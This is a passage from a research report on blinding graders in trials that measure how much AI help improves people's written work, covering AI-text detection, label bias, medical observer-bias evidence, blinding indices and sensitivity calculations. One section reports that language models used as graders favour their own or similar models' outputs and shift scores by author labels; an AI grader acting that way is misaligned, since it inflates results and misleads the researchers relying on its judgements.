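The cues also depend on the model. When Desai and colleagues asked leading AI models to explain how they recognized each company's writing, the explanations often mentioned invented sources and quotes in news articles by Google's Gemini. For OpenAI's GPT models, they mentioned the opposite habit of pointing out gaps in the evidence. A grader who looks for invented sources might therefore identify participants who used one chatbot but miss those who used another.

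### Why AI-assisted text is harder to recognize

Most of the high accuracy figures come from text that AI wrote from start to finish. But in an uplift trial, many people in the AI arm will edit the chatbot's text, mix it with their own or use only its ideas.

In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) scored texts on 14 features, such as sentence length, punctuation and vocabulary variety. A classifier that adds up these features distinguished wholly AI-written text from human text with over 90% accuracy in most tests. The AI texts' vocabulary was about two standard deviations more varied. But when AI had only edited a human text, vocabulary became only slightly more varied, and another telltale feature moved in the opposite direction. The classifier was much worse at telling these edited texts from unedited human writing.

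The strongest detectors also lose accuracy when a person supplies the ideas and AI writes or polishes the prose. Claude Fable 5.2 recognized 81% of such texts, compared with 96.5% of texts written wholly by AI. Some of the misses may hardly count as errors, because Desai and colleagues treated any AI-edited text as AI prose, and the lightest edits in one of their datasets typically changed only 2% of the words. *MixDetect* (2026) reports that older detection software can't measure partial editing at all.

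*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of AI text detection in Russian, cites an experiment with about 6,500 texts. Edits by human experts made AI text harder to detect, but AI text edited by another model still didn't pass as human.

Ordinary readers often fail to recognize text that AI has altered. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), readers correctly identified 43% of the AI-altered posts and 67% of the human-written ones. They seemed to assume that a person had written a post unless something looked wrong. Graders in an uplift trial might not assume this, because they often know that half the participants had access to AI.

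The study most like an uplift trial found that essays written with AI access sounded only slightly less human than those written without it. *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (Christenson, de Langis and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 24 students to write a short opinion essay with no AI, with up to three questions to a chatbot, or with unlimited use. Two writing consultants then rated how human each essay sounded, from 1 to 5. The averages were 4.9 without AI and 4.6 in both groups with it. Most students had started writing before they asked the chatbot anything, which may be why the difference was so small.

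Mistakes and clumsy sentences in the essays written without AI may have been a bigger clue to group than polished sentences in the essays written with it. The consultants gave the essays without AI an average of 3.9 for sentence structure and grammar, compared with 4.9 for limited AI use and 4.7 for unlimited use. With only eight students per group, these differences could be due to chance.

Readers might also notice things the usual measurements miss. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) gave 21 people the same chatbot and warned about half of them that software would check their essays for AI. Judges who saw one essay from each group picked the warned writer's essay as human 54% of the time, although the two groups' essays didn't differ on any measured feature. Tabach's statistical test treats all 1,999 comparisons as independent, but they involve only 21 writers, so a couple of unusually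 natural writers in the warned group could explain the result.

Graders can find the AI arm harder to recognize when its participants vary in how much AI text they use. Suppose a grader flags 90% of wholly AI-written plans, 45% of plans that mix AI and human writing, and 10% of plans that people wrote in their own words. If 30% of the AI arm submit wholly AI-written plans, 40% mix and 30% write their own, the grader flags 0.3 × 90% + 0.4 × 45% + 0.3 × 10% = 48% of the AI arm. The grader also flags 10% of the control arm. If the arms are the same size, overall accuracy is (48% + 90%)/2 = 69%, compared with 90% if everyone in the AI arm had submitted wholly AI-written plans. The grader misses about half of the AI arm's plans, but 83% of the flagged plans come from that arm.

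AI ideas may still be recognizable when people write in their own words. In a study by Desai and colleagues, people wrote some of the stories themselves using an AI's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to AI in 98% of these stories, while the other leading models did so in 30% to 80%. Human graders may not be able to do this, and technical plans leave less room for a recognizable plot than stories do.

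The task can also make the two arms look more alike. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* points out that in studies of edited text, the people who supply the human examples usually write with no required sections or length. But participants in a trial all follow the same instructions. If the instructions require five numbered steps, both arms will produce them, and graders can't use lists to tell the arms apart.

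But graders in a trial have an advantage over readers in most detection studies because they read dozens of answers to the same question, many from the same chatbot. A grader who sees the same unusual example in the same place in six plans may work out where it came from, even if they are not good at recognizing AI text in general.

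## How recognizing AI help can shift a grader's score

A grader who works out that a plan came from the AI arm may still give it the same score. AI-assisted work can also score differently from unassisted work even if the grader never considers where it came from.

### Quality, style and belief

In the invented trial of 100 novices, AI help can change a plan's score in three ways. First, the chatbot may point out a step that the novice would have missed, so the plan is better and deserves more points. That is real uplift, and blinding shouldn't remove it.

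The chatbot may also supply headings, clean grammar and confident prose, which a grader may enjoy or find tiresome. The grader would react the same way to a person who wrote like that, so this effect remains even when blinding works perfectly. It is a measurement error if the score should show whether a plan would work, but not in a trial about business letters, where pleasant prose is part of the job.

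Finally, the grader may change the score because they believe AI helped. A grader who distrusts AI might take off a point because AI text often contains mistakes, even if the plan being graded has none. Only this effect, which comes from the grader's belief, is a failure of blinding. A control participant who worked without AI but writes in tidy lists would lose the same point if the grader wrongly suspected AI.

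Researchers can separate belief from the other two effects by putting both true and false labels on the same texts. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) did this with written advice. Of its 500 participants, 255 saw advice labelled as AI-written and 245 saw advice labelled as human-written. Whatever the label, advice written by AI was rated higher than advice written by humans, averaging 4.05 compared with 3.46. But advice labelled as AI-written averaged 3.60, lower than the 3.91 for advice labelled as human-written.

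The AI's text raised its score by 0.59 points, and the AI label lowered it by 0.31. If the two effects add up, readers who saw only correct labels would have put the AI ahead by 0.28 points. The experiment can't show how much of the 0.59 came from better advice and how much from a more appealing style, because both are in the text.

### How much belief can change the result

Let b be the number of points that graders add to work they believe is AI-assisted, so that a penalty makes b negative. They believe this about a share c of the AI arm's plans and a share f of the control arm's. Belief then changes the AI arm's average by b × c and the control arm's by b × f. Subtracting one average from the other gives

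measured difference = true difference + b(c − f)

Here, "true difference" means the difference the same graders would have found if they had never thought about AI, so it still includes any effect of style.

Suppose the true gain is 0.5 points and graders suspect AI in 70% of the AI arm's plans and 20% of the control arm's. If they take a point off each suspected plan (b = −1), the AI arm loses 0.7 points on average and the control arm loses 0.2, so the measured gain is zero. If they add a point instead (b = +1), the measured gain is 1.0, twice the true gain.

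Graders' strong feelings about AI have little effect on the result if they can't tell the arms apart. When the arms are the same size, c − f equals twice the graders' accuracy, minus one. Graders who guess the arm correctly 75% of the time therefore have a c − f of 0.5, as in the example. At 55% accuracy, even a full-point penalty shifts the result by only 0.1 points.

The biases of graders with opposite attitudes don't always cancel out, though. Suppose two graders score every plan. One takes off a point for AI help and recognizes it well (c − f = 0.6), while the other adds a point but hardly ever recognizes it (c − f = 0.1). Their attitudes average to zero, but the trial's result is 0.25 points too low.

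The formula also uses the same b for every suspected plan, but a grader might forgive AI help with spelling and not a pasted answer, or might take points off only weak plans.

### Experiments with AI labels

A label affects what readers believe about how a work was produced, so experiments that vary only the label can estimate b. Most of these experiments have used ordinary readers, and many have used fiction or poetry.

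In the largest set of studies, 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants, people consistently rated creative writing lower when they believed that an AI had written it or helped write it (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*). The average drop was 6.2%, according to *Lit bots beware*, a University of Michigan summary of the research. A drop of that size would take about 0.4 points off a plan that would otherwise score 6. With a c − f of 0.5, it would lower the measured uplift by about 0.2 points.

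Other experiments found little or no effect. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) had 254 people read one of two very short stories, which was labelled as human-written, labelled as AI-written or given no author. The label had no reliable effect on ratings of creativity, enjoyment or originality, or on whether people would recommend the story. But people guessed that a story labelled as human-written took about two and a half hours of work, and that one labelled as AI-written took far less. A grader who rewards apparent effort might therefore score work differently after recognizing AI help, even if a grader who judges only the text would not.

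Martin Abel of Bowdoin College had 654 people read a short story, telling some that it was by a human and others that it was by an AI. The AI label lowered readers' assessment of the story, but they spent as much time reading it and were willing to pay or work just as much to finish it. The unchanged behavior offers little reassurance for uplift trials, because graders provide stated assessments.

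Results for factual text are also mixed. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) lists earlier experiments in which AI labels lowered ratings of accuracy or quality, and others that found no significant effect. In its own experiment, with a representative sample of British adults, a label made an article seem less accurate but had few other effects.

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes research on the "Replicant Effect", in which people trust AI-written text less when they believe it is mixed with human work. Graders in an uplift trial usually believe they are reading such a mix, so suspicion of AI use may matter most in their setting.

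### What expert readers do

Experts don't always give lower scores to work that involved AI. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) describe a study by Akpinar and colleagues in which machine-learning experts rated three versions of a paper's abstract, one written by people, one generated by AI and one edited by AI. Experts who knew how each version was produced rated all three higher than experts who had to guess did, and they chose the AI-edited version most often. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues also cite a study in which decisions to accept scientific abstracts didn't depend on whether AI had written them.

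The best recent evidence of a penalty from professional graders comes from university admissions. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, asked five admissions officers at a US public policy programme to rate up to 100 essays each, half of them probably written by AI. The officers rated each essay's quality and the likelihood that AI had written it, both on a scale from 1 to 6.

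The more graders suspected that AI had written an essay, the lower they scored it. The researchers adjusted for an AI model's rating of the essay's quality, the applicant's background and whether software had identified the essay as AI-written. With those adjustments, each step up the suspicion scale was associated with a score about 0.11 points lower. The drop from "very likely human" to "very likely AI" was 0.55 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.0. Actual AI authorship made no clear difference once the researchers had accounted for suspicion.

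Graders recognize AI help imperfectly, which limits how much this would distort a trial. The officers suspected roughly 72% of the AI essays and 34% of the human ones, so c − f, the difference between those rates, was about 0.38. If a suspected essay is typically rated three steps higher on the suspicion scale than an unsuspected one, then b, the change in score when an essay is suspected, is about −0.33, and the AI group's relative score falls by about 0.12 points.

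But nobody assigned suspicion at random, so the officers may have suspected AI because they found an essay dull. The adjustment for quality can't rule this out, because the AI model's ratings correlated at only 0.70 with the officers' own. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) argues that liking a work can influence beliefs about who made it, and that people who love a piece of AI-generated art tend to think a human made it. In one of its analyses, 230 people rated ten poems before saying whether each was by a human or an AI. But they knew the study was about authorship, so they could have decided who wrote a poem while reading it, before rating it.

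The programme had also banned AI use, so some officers may have been punishing people for breaking that rule. Graders have no reason to do this in a trial that gave participants the AI.

The penalty could also depend on the quality of the work. Leysen and colleagues cite an analysis of real peer reviews in which reviewers gave lower ratings to weak papers that contained detectable AI text, but not to strong papers that did. This would be a problem for uplift trials, because most of the plans come from novices and are likely to be weak.

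### How much AI help the grader suspects

Leysen and colleagues' own experiment used AI models as reviewers, so it is less relevant to human graders, but it is an unusually good test of whether the amount of AI help matters. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and changed only the statement about how the authors had used AI. Six AI models then wrote 23,652 reviews.

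None of the six gave significantly different ratings when the statement said AI had helped with writing, code or research than when it said no AI was used. All six gave lower ratings on average when the statement said AI had done everything. Three of the six rated the paper significantly lower when the statement described an AI agent that had run the experiments and drafted the paper under supervision.

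If human graders react similarly, b may be near zero for a plan that looks polished by AI and clearly negative for one that looks pasted from a chatbot. The bias would then depend on how participants used the chatbot, so two trials with the same graders could be biased by different amounts.

A small penalty can also matter more when a trial has a pass mark. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers, then had one accepted paper at a time disclose that an AI agent had done much of the work. For the reviewers with a significant penalty, disclosure raised the share of accepted papers that were rejected by 8 to 18 percentage points above the share that a second review would have rejected anyway.

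### Length and fluency

Kelly and colleagues warn that AI can raise scores through superficial fluency or verbosity without improving the ability that a trial is meant to measure. They don't estimate the size of the effect.

After the release of ChatGPT, essays in the admissions study improved a lot in grammar, style and clarity, but less in substance, such as whether they answered the question or showed leadership. A single overall score doesn't show how much of an improvement came from the prose. If AI improves the prose by 2 points and the content by 0.5, a grader who gives prose a fifth of the weight will report a gain of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8 points, while a grader who ignores prose will report 0.5.

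Length can raise scores even when graders use a strict checklist. A chatbot may list eight possible approaches where a novice would name one. If the checklist gives a point for mentioning the right approach, the long answer gets the point even if its author doesn't know which of the eight to choose. OpenAI has similarly cautioned about longer answers and completeness scores.

A longer plan may score higher because it contains more useful information, so an effect of length isn't necessarily bias. A correlation between length and score can't distinguish bias from better content, since people who know more also tend to write more. To separate them, researchers would need to give graders short and long versions of the same content. Without such experiments, estimates of how length affects expert scores in uplift trials are mostly guesswork.

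### When the grader is an AI

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that language models used as graders preferred their own outputs. Another study that year suggested that this preference may come from how familiar the text is to the model. If so, models would also favour text written by similar models.

Some of the later results that Leysen and colleagues summarize point the same way. Studies from 2025 found that AI reviewers rated AI-written papers above human-written ones, and that models choosing between descriptions of the same item preferred the AI-written one. But a 2026 analysis of real peer reviews found that the apparent leniency of AI-assisted reviews towards AI-assisted papers disappeared once the researchers accounted for the papers' quality.

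Labels can shift AI graders' scores in the other direction. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) asked people and 13 AI models to judge literary passages with no labels, correct labels or false labels that presented AI text as human. Both people and models favoured passages labelled as human, and the models still did so when the labels were just "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". In another study that Leysen and colleagues cite, scores rose when a label named Claude as the author and fell when it named Gemini, regardless of which model had written the text.

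An AI grader in an uplift trial would normally see no labels, so a preference for familiar text is probably a greater danger than bias from labels. This preference would make the uplift look too large. Removing names and arm labels doesn't help, because the preference is for the text itself. The risk is greatest when the grader is the same model that participants used.

### Unblinded assessors in medical trials

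Medical researchers have studied the effect of belief directly by having blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same patients. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) combined 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed. Unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% on average.

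Unblinded assessors were more lenient towards all patients, but especially towards treated ones. Compared with blinded assessors, they recorded 18% fewer treatment failures in the control groups and 35% fewer in the treated groups. In the typical trial, changing the verdict on only about 3% of patients would have removed the bias.

A second review by the same group, *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (2013), covers trials that are closer to an uplift trial because their assessors used rating scales. In 16 trials with 2,854 patients, unblinded assessors reported a benefit 0.23 standard deviations larger than blinded assessors did (interval 0.06 to 0.40). In the invented trial, that difference would be 0.46 points.

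Comparisons between different trials give less consistent results. For subjective outcomes, including highly subjective ones, the MetaBLIND study by Moustgaard and colleagues found no average difference between trials with and without blinded assessors. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023), a broader review, combined 12 studies of this kind and found an exaggeration of 18%, with low certainty. Its estimate from comparisons within trials was 14%, with higher certainty.

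| Source | What it compared | Trials | Ratio of odds ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2012) | Assessors of the same patients | 21 | 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Assessors within the same trials | 83 | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Different trials | 1,579 in meta-analyses, plus 155 others | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) |
| Moustgaard and colleagues | Different trials | 397 | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |

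Differences in trial quality don't easily explain MetaBLIND's result. Trials that blind their assessors tend to be better run in other ways, and Moustgaard and colleagues point out that this should make a lack of blinding look more harmful than it is. Errors in classifying trials are a better explanation, since the researchers often had to infer from published reports who had been blinded. Comparisons within trials avoid most of these problems because a blinded and an unblinded assessor judge the same patients, so they deserve more weight here. They also match an uplift trial, where two graders could read the same plan with only one knowing which arm it came from.

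Still, the medical figures may not apply well to uplift trials. Unblinded assessors know every patient's arm, so their c − f is 1, whereas graders who read unlabelled plans can only guess. With a c − f of 0.5, the bias of 0.46 points would shrink to 0.23. Also, uplift graders who recognize a chatbot's prose start out blinded and become unblinded. Both of Hróbjartsson and colleagues' reviews left out trials in which this had clearly happened to the assessors, for instance because an X-ray showed the material used in the new treatment.

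Medical assessors also often hope that a new treatment works, and some had treated the patients themselves. Graders may have no such hope for a chatbot. Even in medicine, the bias can favour the older treatment. In one trial, unblinded assessors seemed to favour the intravenous version of a drug over a new pill version. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using their average estimate of bias to correct individual trials, because nobody can safely predict the direction or size of the bias in any one trial.

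### Why the direction is uncertain in misuse studies

In a misuse study, experts may grade plans for a dangerous project, and their beliefs about AI could move the scores either way. A grader who worries that chatbots make novices dangerous may read an AI-assisted plan generously. If one step is vague, the grader may assume that the participant could get the details from the chatbot, and give credit that a control participant wouldn't get for the same sentence, which makes b positive.

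A grader who has often seen chatbots invent references may instead assume that a smooth plan contains hidden mistakes. This distrust may be partly justified, because the chatbots in Hong and colleagues' trial often gave incorrect advice. But if graders check more carefully the plans they suspect were written with AI help, they will find more of the real mistakes in those plans and miss similar ones in others, making b negative even though each deduction is correct.

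The effect of knowing about AI help also depends on what the grader has to judge. A plan's origin is irrelevant to whether it is complete and correct. But when judging whether the participant could carry it out, a grader may reasonably think that a polished plan is weaker evidence of ability if the participant had a chatbot. Leysen and colleagues also cite research finding that people see known AI users as less competent. However, a real attacker would probably still have the chatbot while carrying out the plan, so marking the participant down could understate the danger.

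Drug trials that record harms offer a rough parallel. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compared 858 trials and found no average difference in estimated harms between those with and without blinded assessors (a ratio of 1.00, with an interval of 0.94 to 1.07). This is mildly reassuring, but there could also be no average difference if assessors exaggerate harms in some trials and overlook them in others.

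None of the label experiments described here had experts grade misuse plans, so the best available guess at b comes from other fields. The AI label on written advice lowered ratings by 0.26 standard deviations, and unblinded medical assessors shifted results by 0.23. Either figure would put b at about half a point in the invented trial, positive or negative. With a c − f of 0.5, a measured uplift of one point could then reflect a true uplift of 0.75 to 1.25, before counting random error. A penalty would have to be about twice as large to hide a true gain of 0.5 points completely, which is possible in a single trial, especially if its few graders share the same view of AI.

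## Testing and protecting the blinding of graders

Graders' beliefs about AI can distort the measured uplift only if graders suspect AI more often in one arm than in the other. Researchers can reduce this difference by preparing the written work carefully before graders score it. After scoring, they can ask graders to guess where each text came from, though medical researchers disagree about what such guesses prove.

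### Preparing the texts

In the invented trial of 100 novices, the researchers would first remove anything that identifies the participant or the arm, including file names, author details, edit histories and links to saved chats. Some traces are easy to miss, such as a web address that ends with the chatbot's name or stray asterisks from its formatting. A participant may write "the AI suggested this", so it helps to tell everyone beforehand not to mention their tools in the plan.

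Someone who won't grade then gives each plan a random code and keeps the key. Numbering the plans in order of arrival would be a mistake if the arms worked in separate sessions, because plans 1 to 50 might all come from the same arm.

The next step is to shuffle the plans from all arms together, in a different order for each grader. This also protects against changes in a grader's standards. Suppose a grader becomes steadily stricter, so that the last of 100 plans gets a point less than it would have got at the start. If all the AI arm's plans came first, their average score would gain half a point relative to the other plans because of the order alone.

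Graders should have no other role in the study, because a staff member who ran the sessions might remember which novice had a particular idea and whether that novice was using a chatbot. Graders also need to apply the same criteria to both arms. Kelly and colleagues ask researchers to register these criteria before collecting data, and to report the results under both versions if they have to change the criteria during the study.

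Finally, the researchers lock the scores before anyone matches codes to arms. Otherwise, a grader might change a plan's score after learning that the plan came from the AI arm. Active Site's couriers and mixed batches served a similar purpose for laboratory samples.

Researchers also have to decide what to tell the graders. In *AI in the Hot Seat*, 30 evaluators scored answers about heart emergencies from five physicians and seven language models. The researchers falsely told them that the study compared twelve doctors in training, so they had no reason to look for AI. Researchers running an uplift trial could get some of the same benefit without deception by telling graders that every plan comes from a human participant and not mentioning chatbots. Graders who know the research team's field may still guess that AI is involved.

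### Bang's index and James's index

Researchers test the blinding by asking graders whether each text came from the AI arm or the control arm, and letting them answer "don't know". *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* reports that most medical trials never measure the quality of their blinding.

A weaker check is whether any grader mentions recognizing a source. In *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology*, researchers removed model names, metadata and formatting from the answers of five language models, and none of the three graders reported recognizing a model. But a grader who has a guess about the source may not mention it unless asked about each text.

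Bang's index, published in 2004, summarizes the guesses about one arm:

Bang's index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) / all guesses, including "don't know"

Suppose graders make 60 guesses about plans from the AI arm, of which 36 are correct, 12 are incorrect and 12 are "don't know". The index is (36 − 12)/60 = 0.40. It would be 1 if every guess were correct, 0 if correct and incorrect guesses were equally common, and −1 if every guess were wrong. If the guesses are independent, the 95% interval is about 0.20 to 0.60. The uncertainty is larger if the guesses come from only two or three graders, because one perceptive grader can account for many of the correct guesses.

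Some researchers consider blinding successful if a blinding index is below 0.2 or 0.3. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) calls these cutoffs ad hoc and recommends reporting the estimate with its interval instead.

The blinding index for one arm can be misleading on its own. In one acupuncture trial, all 42 patients who had real acupuncture guessed correctly, which gives an index of 1. But 19 of the 21 patients who had sham acupuncture also thought it was real, which gives an index of −0.81. Patients in both arms believed nearly the same thing, so their beliefs probably did little to favour either treatment.

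Graders who suspect AI use regardless of arm would produce the same pattern. The quantity that matters for the measured uplift is c − f, where c is the share of AI-arm plans that graders suspect of AI use and f is the share of control plans they suspect. If graders are unsure equally often about both arms, c − f is half the sum of the two Bang indices. Suppose that of 60 guesses about control plans, 30 are correct, 18 are incorrect and 12 are "don't know", so the control index is 0.20. With an AI-arm index of 0.40, c − f is (0.40 + 0.20)/2 = 0.30, which is the difference between the 60% of AI-arm plans and the 30% of control plans that graders suspected.

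James's index, from 1996, gives a single number for both arms and runs in the opposite direction. It is 0 when everyone guesses correctly, 0.5 when everyone guesses at random and 1 when everyone is unsure. "Don't know" answers have the most influence on it. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues calculated both indices for several invented sets of guesses, with 100 people in each arm:

| Guesses in each arm | Bang's index, each arm | James's index |
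|---|---|---|
| 50 correct, 50 incorrect | 0 | 0.5 |
| 50 correct, 50 unsure | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 15 correct, 85 unsure | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 100 incorrect | −1 | 1 |

James's index is the same when all graders guess at random as when half know the correct arm and half answer "don't know". Bang's two figures, one for each arm, are more useful for an uplift trial because they show how graders' suspicions differ between the arms.

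At least among patients, those who answer "don't know" when asked which treatment they received do seem not to know. In a trial of statins, researchers pressed people who had given that answer to choose. 48% of those taking a statin guessed that they were taking a statin, as did 44% of those taking a placebo.

The cardiologists who reviewed heart measurements in He and colleagues' trial had Bang indices of only 0.07 and 0.09. Graders of written plans can identify the source much more often. In Liu and colleagues' project-plan test, the recognition rates were 79% for AI plans and 72% for human ones, which give indices of 0.58 and 0.44.

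### Why a high index need not mean bias

A high index doesn't prove that the scores are biased, because graders can also guess the AI arm from the quality of the work. Suppose the graders in the invented trial see no difference in style and score every plan fairly, then guess "AI" for every plan that deserves more than 5.5, halfway between the two arms' averages. They will guess correctly about 60% of the time, so Bang's index will be about 0.20 in each arm. If the true uplift were two points, the index would be 0.38 without any bias, nearly as high as the 0.40 in the example above.

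Lensen, Afroz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching*, show how strongly results can affect participants' guesses about which treatment they received. Women who were trying to conceive had either a minor procedure on the lining of the womb or a sham version. The procedure had no detectable effect on pregnancy. Among women who guessed at the end of the trial, all nine who became pregnant after the real procedure thought they had received it. Five of the eight who became pregnant after the sham also thought they had received the real procedure, compared with only 15 of the 62 who had the sham and didn't become pregnant. There were few pregnancies, but the women seem to have taken pregnancy as a sign that they had received the real procedure.

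Doubts of this kind led the CONSORT group to change its advice on reporting medical trials. The 2001 checklist included an item on how authors had assessed the success of blinding. Schulz, Altman and Moher removed that item in *CONSORT 2010 Statement* (2010), citing a lack of empirical evidence for the practice and theoretical concerns about the validity of such assessments. The 2025 checklist replaced the 2010 one and covers who was blinded and how.

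The concern about validity applies even more to graders than to patients, because graders have to read the plan before they can guess, and reading it shows them how good it is. Patients can guess before the outcome is known, as about half the women in Lensen and colleagues' study did.

### Better ways to ask

One possible solution is to ask graders for the reason behind each guess. This works well when the clue that prompted the guess is unrelated to the outcome. Of the women who correctly guessed that they had had the real procedure and gave a reason, 64% mentioned pain, which is clearly distinct from the outcome, pregnancy. Reasons for guesses about written plans are harder to separate from the quality of the plan. Liu and colleagues' reviewers sometimes suspected AI because a plan had an unrealistic timeline or listed irrelevant methods, and a fair grader would mark a plan down for those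 flaws even without suspecting AI.

Researchers can also ask for the guess before the score, but graders still see the quality of the work when they guess, and the question prompts them to think about AI just before they score. Liu and colleagues' human reviewers guessed first. Christenson and colleagues went further and made "human-written or AI" a category in their essay-grading rubric. The physicians in *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model* rated each answer's quality and possible harm before guessing whether a person or an AI had written it.

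It may not matter much whether AI graders score plans before or after judging who wrote them. When Liu and colleagues had an AI grader score all the plans first, it still rated the AI plans about a point higher than the human ones, as other AI reviewers had done. The researchers didn't try this with people. Asking graders about AI can only influence scores they haven't yet given, so it is safer to lock all the scores before asking.

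Testing style separately is more informative. Researchers could show a second group of readers only passages that earn no marks, such as an opening paragraph that restates the task. If these readers can identify the arm, the writing style reveals it. If they can't, the graders' correct guesses probably came from the content. This test wouldn't show whether graders let their suspicions affect their scores, but it would largely answer the objection about quality. Drug trials have no similar test for patients' guesses, because nobody else can experience a patient's treatment.

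### Forms, length limits and extracted facts

Researchers can also remove cues before grading, but each method may hide some of the AI's real help or add new errors. A fixed answer form makes both arms use the same headings and order. It also shows the control arm what a good plan should contain, which is help a chatbot might otherwise have given only the AI arm. If organizing a plan is part of the skill the trial measures, the form will make the uplift look too small.

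A standard form hides less from graders than one might expect. Liu and colleagues' template required four headed sections, no more than five steps and under 300 words of methodology, but their reviewers recognized most of the plans.

A length limit prevents long answers from scoring higher just because they mention more things. But it can force participants to drop details that would have shown they understood the task. It can also give the AI arm a new advantage, because a chatbot can shorten a plan in seconds, while a control participant may spend half an hour cutting it.

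With extraction, a separate reader lists the factual claims in each plan, and the graders see only the list. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* describes a similar practice in medical research, where a committee sometimes judges events from extracts of patients' records. Extraction hides nearly all of a plan's style, but the extractor still reads the original and may interpret a vague sentence more generously if it sounds confident. Two extractors working independently would catch some of these errors but double the extraction work. A list of facts also makes it hard to judge whether the plan's steps fit together.

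Measuring outcomes with instruments avoids the problem of style, but researchers may have to replace the task they care about with a narrower one or pay for practical work.

### Rewriting every answer in one style

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had a language model rewrite all the human and AI research proposals in one style and format. In a small test, expert judges then told AI proposals from human ones with 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. This result is encouraging but imprecise. If the test had involved 40 guesses, for example, the 95% interval would run from about 35% to 65%.

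A model that rewrites plans to disguise them can also improve them. If a novice writes "check the results somehow" and the model changes this to "compare the results with an independent sample", the novice gets credit for the model's idea. The model can also make a plan worse by leaving out a condition, so that "this works only if the data are complete" becomes "this works". Improvements will probably help the control arm more, because its texts are rougher, and that would lower the measured uplift.

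To guard against such changes, a member of Si and colleagues' team checked that each human proposal still had all its original content. In an uplift trial, it would be better for someone who doesn't know which arm is which to check the plans from both. Researchers could also have one group of graders score the original version of every plan and another group score the rewritten version. If the uplift were 1.0 points with the originals and 0.7 after rewriting, up to 0.3 points might come from style or from graders' beliefs. Some of that gap could also come from changes to the content, so the content check would still be necessary.

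Light editing by hand changes AI answers less. Ding, Soldà and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading*, slipped answers from two AI models in among students' take-home exams at ETH Zurich. They removed restated questions, extra headings and unnecessary reasoning from the AI answers, and turned most bullet points into paragraphs. One grader became suspicious while grading. The others said they couldn't distinguish the AI answers from students' work, even after learning which answers were AI-generated.

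Blinding these graders was easier than blinding graders in an uplift trial would be. They didn't know about the experiment, and each exam had more than 120 student submissions but only two from AI. Some students may also have used AI, which would have made their answers look more like the AI ones. The researchers also edited only the AI answers. An uplift trial shouldn't do this, because the editor would have to know which plans came from which arm and could improve or weaken the ones they edited.

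Even heavy rewriting leaves clues in the content. *ECHO* (2026) tested software that tries to link anonymous peer reviews to submitted papers. After an AI model paraphrased the reviews into neutral academic English, the information the software could get from style fell from 0.43 to 0.17 bits, but the information from content fell only from 1.12 to 1.09 bits. The software's top ten guesses included the right match 50% of the time, compared with 63% before paraphrasing and 5% expected by chance. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) found that AI rewriting made writers sound more alike but did little to stop software from identifying them by topic.

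Human graders may pick up fewer of these clues than software does. But rewriting won't hide an unusual example that several participants got from the same chatbot, and removing it would change the work the graders are supposed to judge.

### How much bias it would take to erase the result

Since no method guarantees blinding, researchers can calculate how large a bias would have to be to change their conclusion. This is called a sensitivity analysis. If graders add b points to each plan they suspect, the measured uplift shifts by b(c − f), so the bonus that would produce the whole result is

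b = measured uplift / (c − f)

The invented trial found an uplift of one point, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 1.8. Graders would need a smaller bonus to bring the lower end of that interval down to zero, at which point the trial could no longer rule out that the AI had no effect:

| c − f | Bonus that explains the whole uplift | Bonus that brings the interval down to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 points | 2 points |
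| 0.3 | 3.3 points | 0.7 points |
| 0.5 | 2 points | 0.4 points |

A bonus of 10 points is impossible on a scale from 1 to 10, and evidence from other fields suggests that b might be about half a point. A bias of that size wouldn't explain the whole uplift in any row. The interval would still barely exclude zero if c − f were 0.3, but not if it were 0.5.

The "don't know" answers make c − f somewhat uncertain. In the earlier example, graders suspected 60% of the AI arm's plans and were unsure about another 20%. If they actually suspected all of that 20%, but none of the control plans they were unsure about, c − f would rise from 0.3 to 0.5. Researchers can report both figures.

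This calculation also makes the dispute over guessing less important. If graders guess after scoring, and some guess "AI" only because a plan was good, the measured c − f will be higher than the value that affected their scores. The result will then look more fragile than it is, so a trial that passes with the inflated c − f would also pass with the correct one.

When a trial finds little uplift, we can calculate how large a penalty on suspected AI work would have hidden a meaningful gain. Liu and colleagues' human reviewers gave the AI plans an average of 3.51 out of 5 and the human plans 3.52. They suspected 79% of the AI plans and 28% of the human plans of coming from AI, so c − f was 0.51. To hide a true AI advantage of half a point, they would have had to take a full point off every plan they suspected, which seems unlikely on a five-point scale. But a penalty of about 0.2 points could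 have hidden an advantage of 0.1 points.

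## Agreement between expert graders

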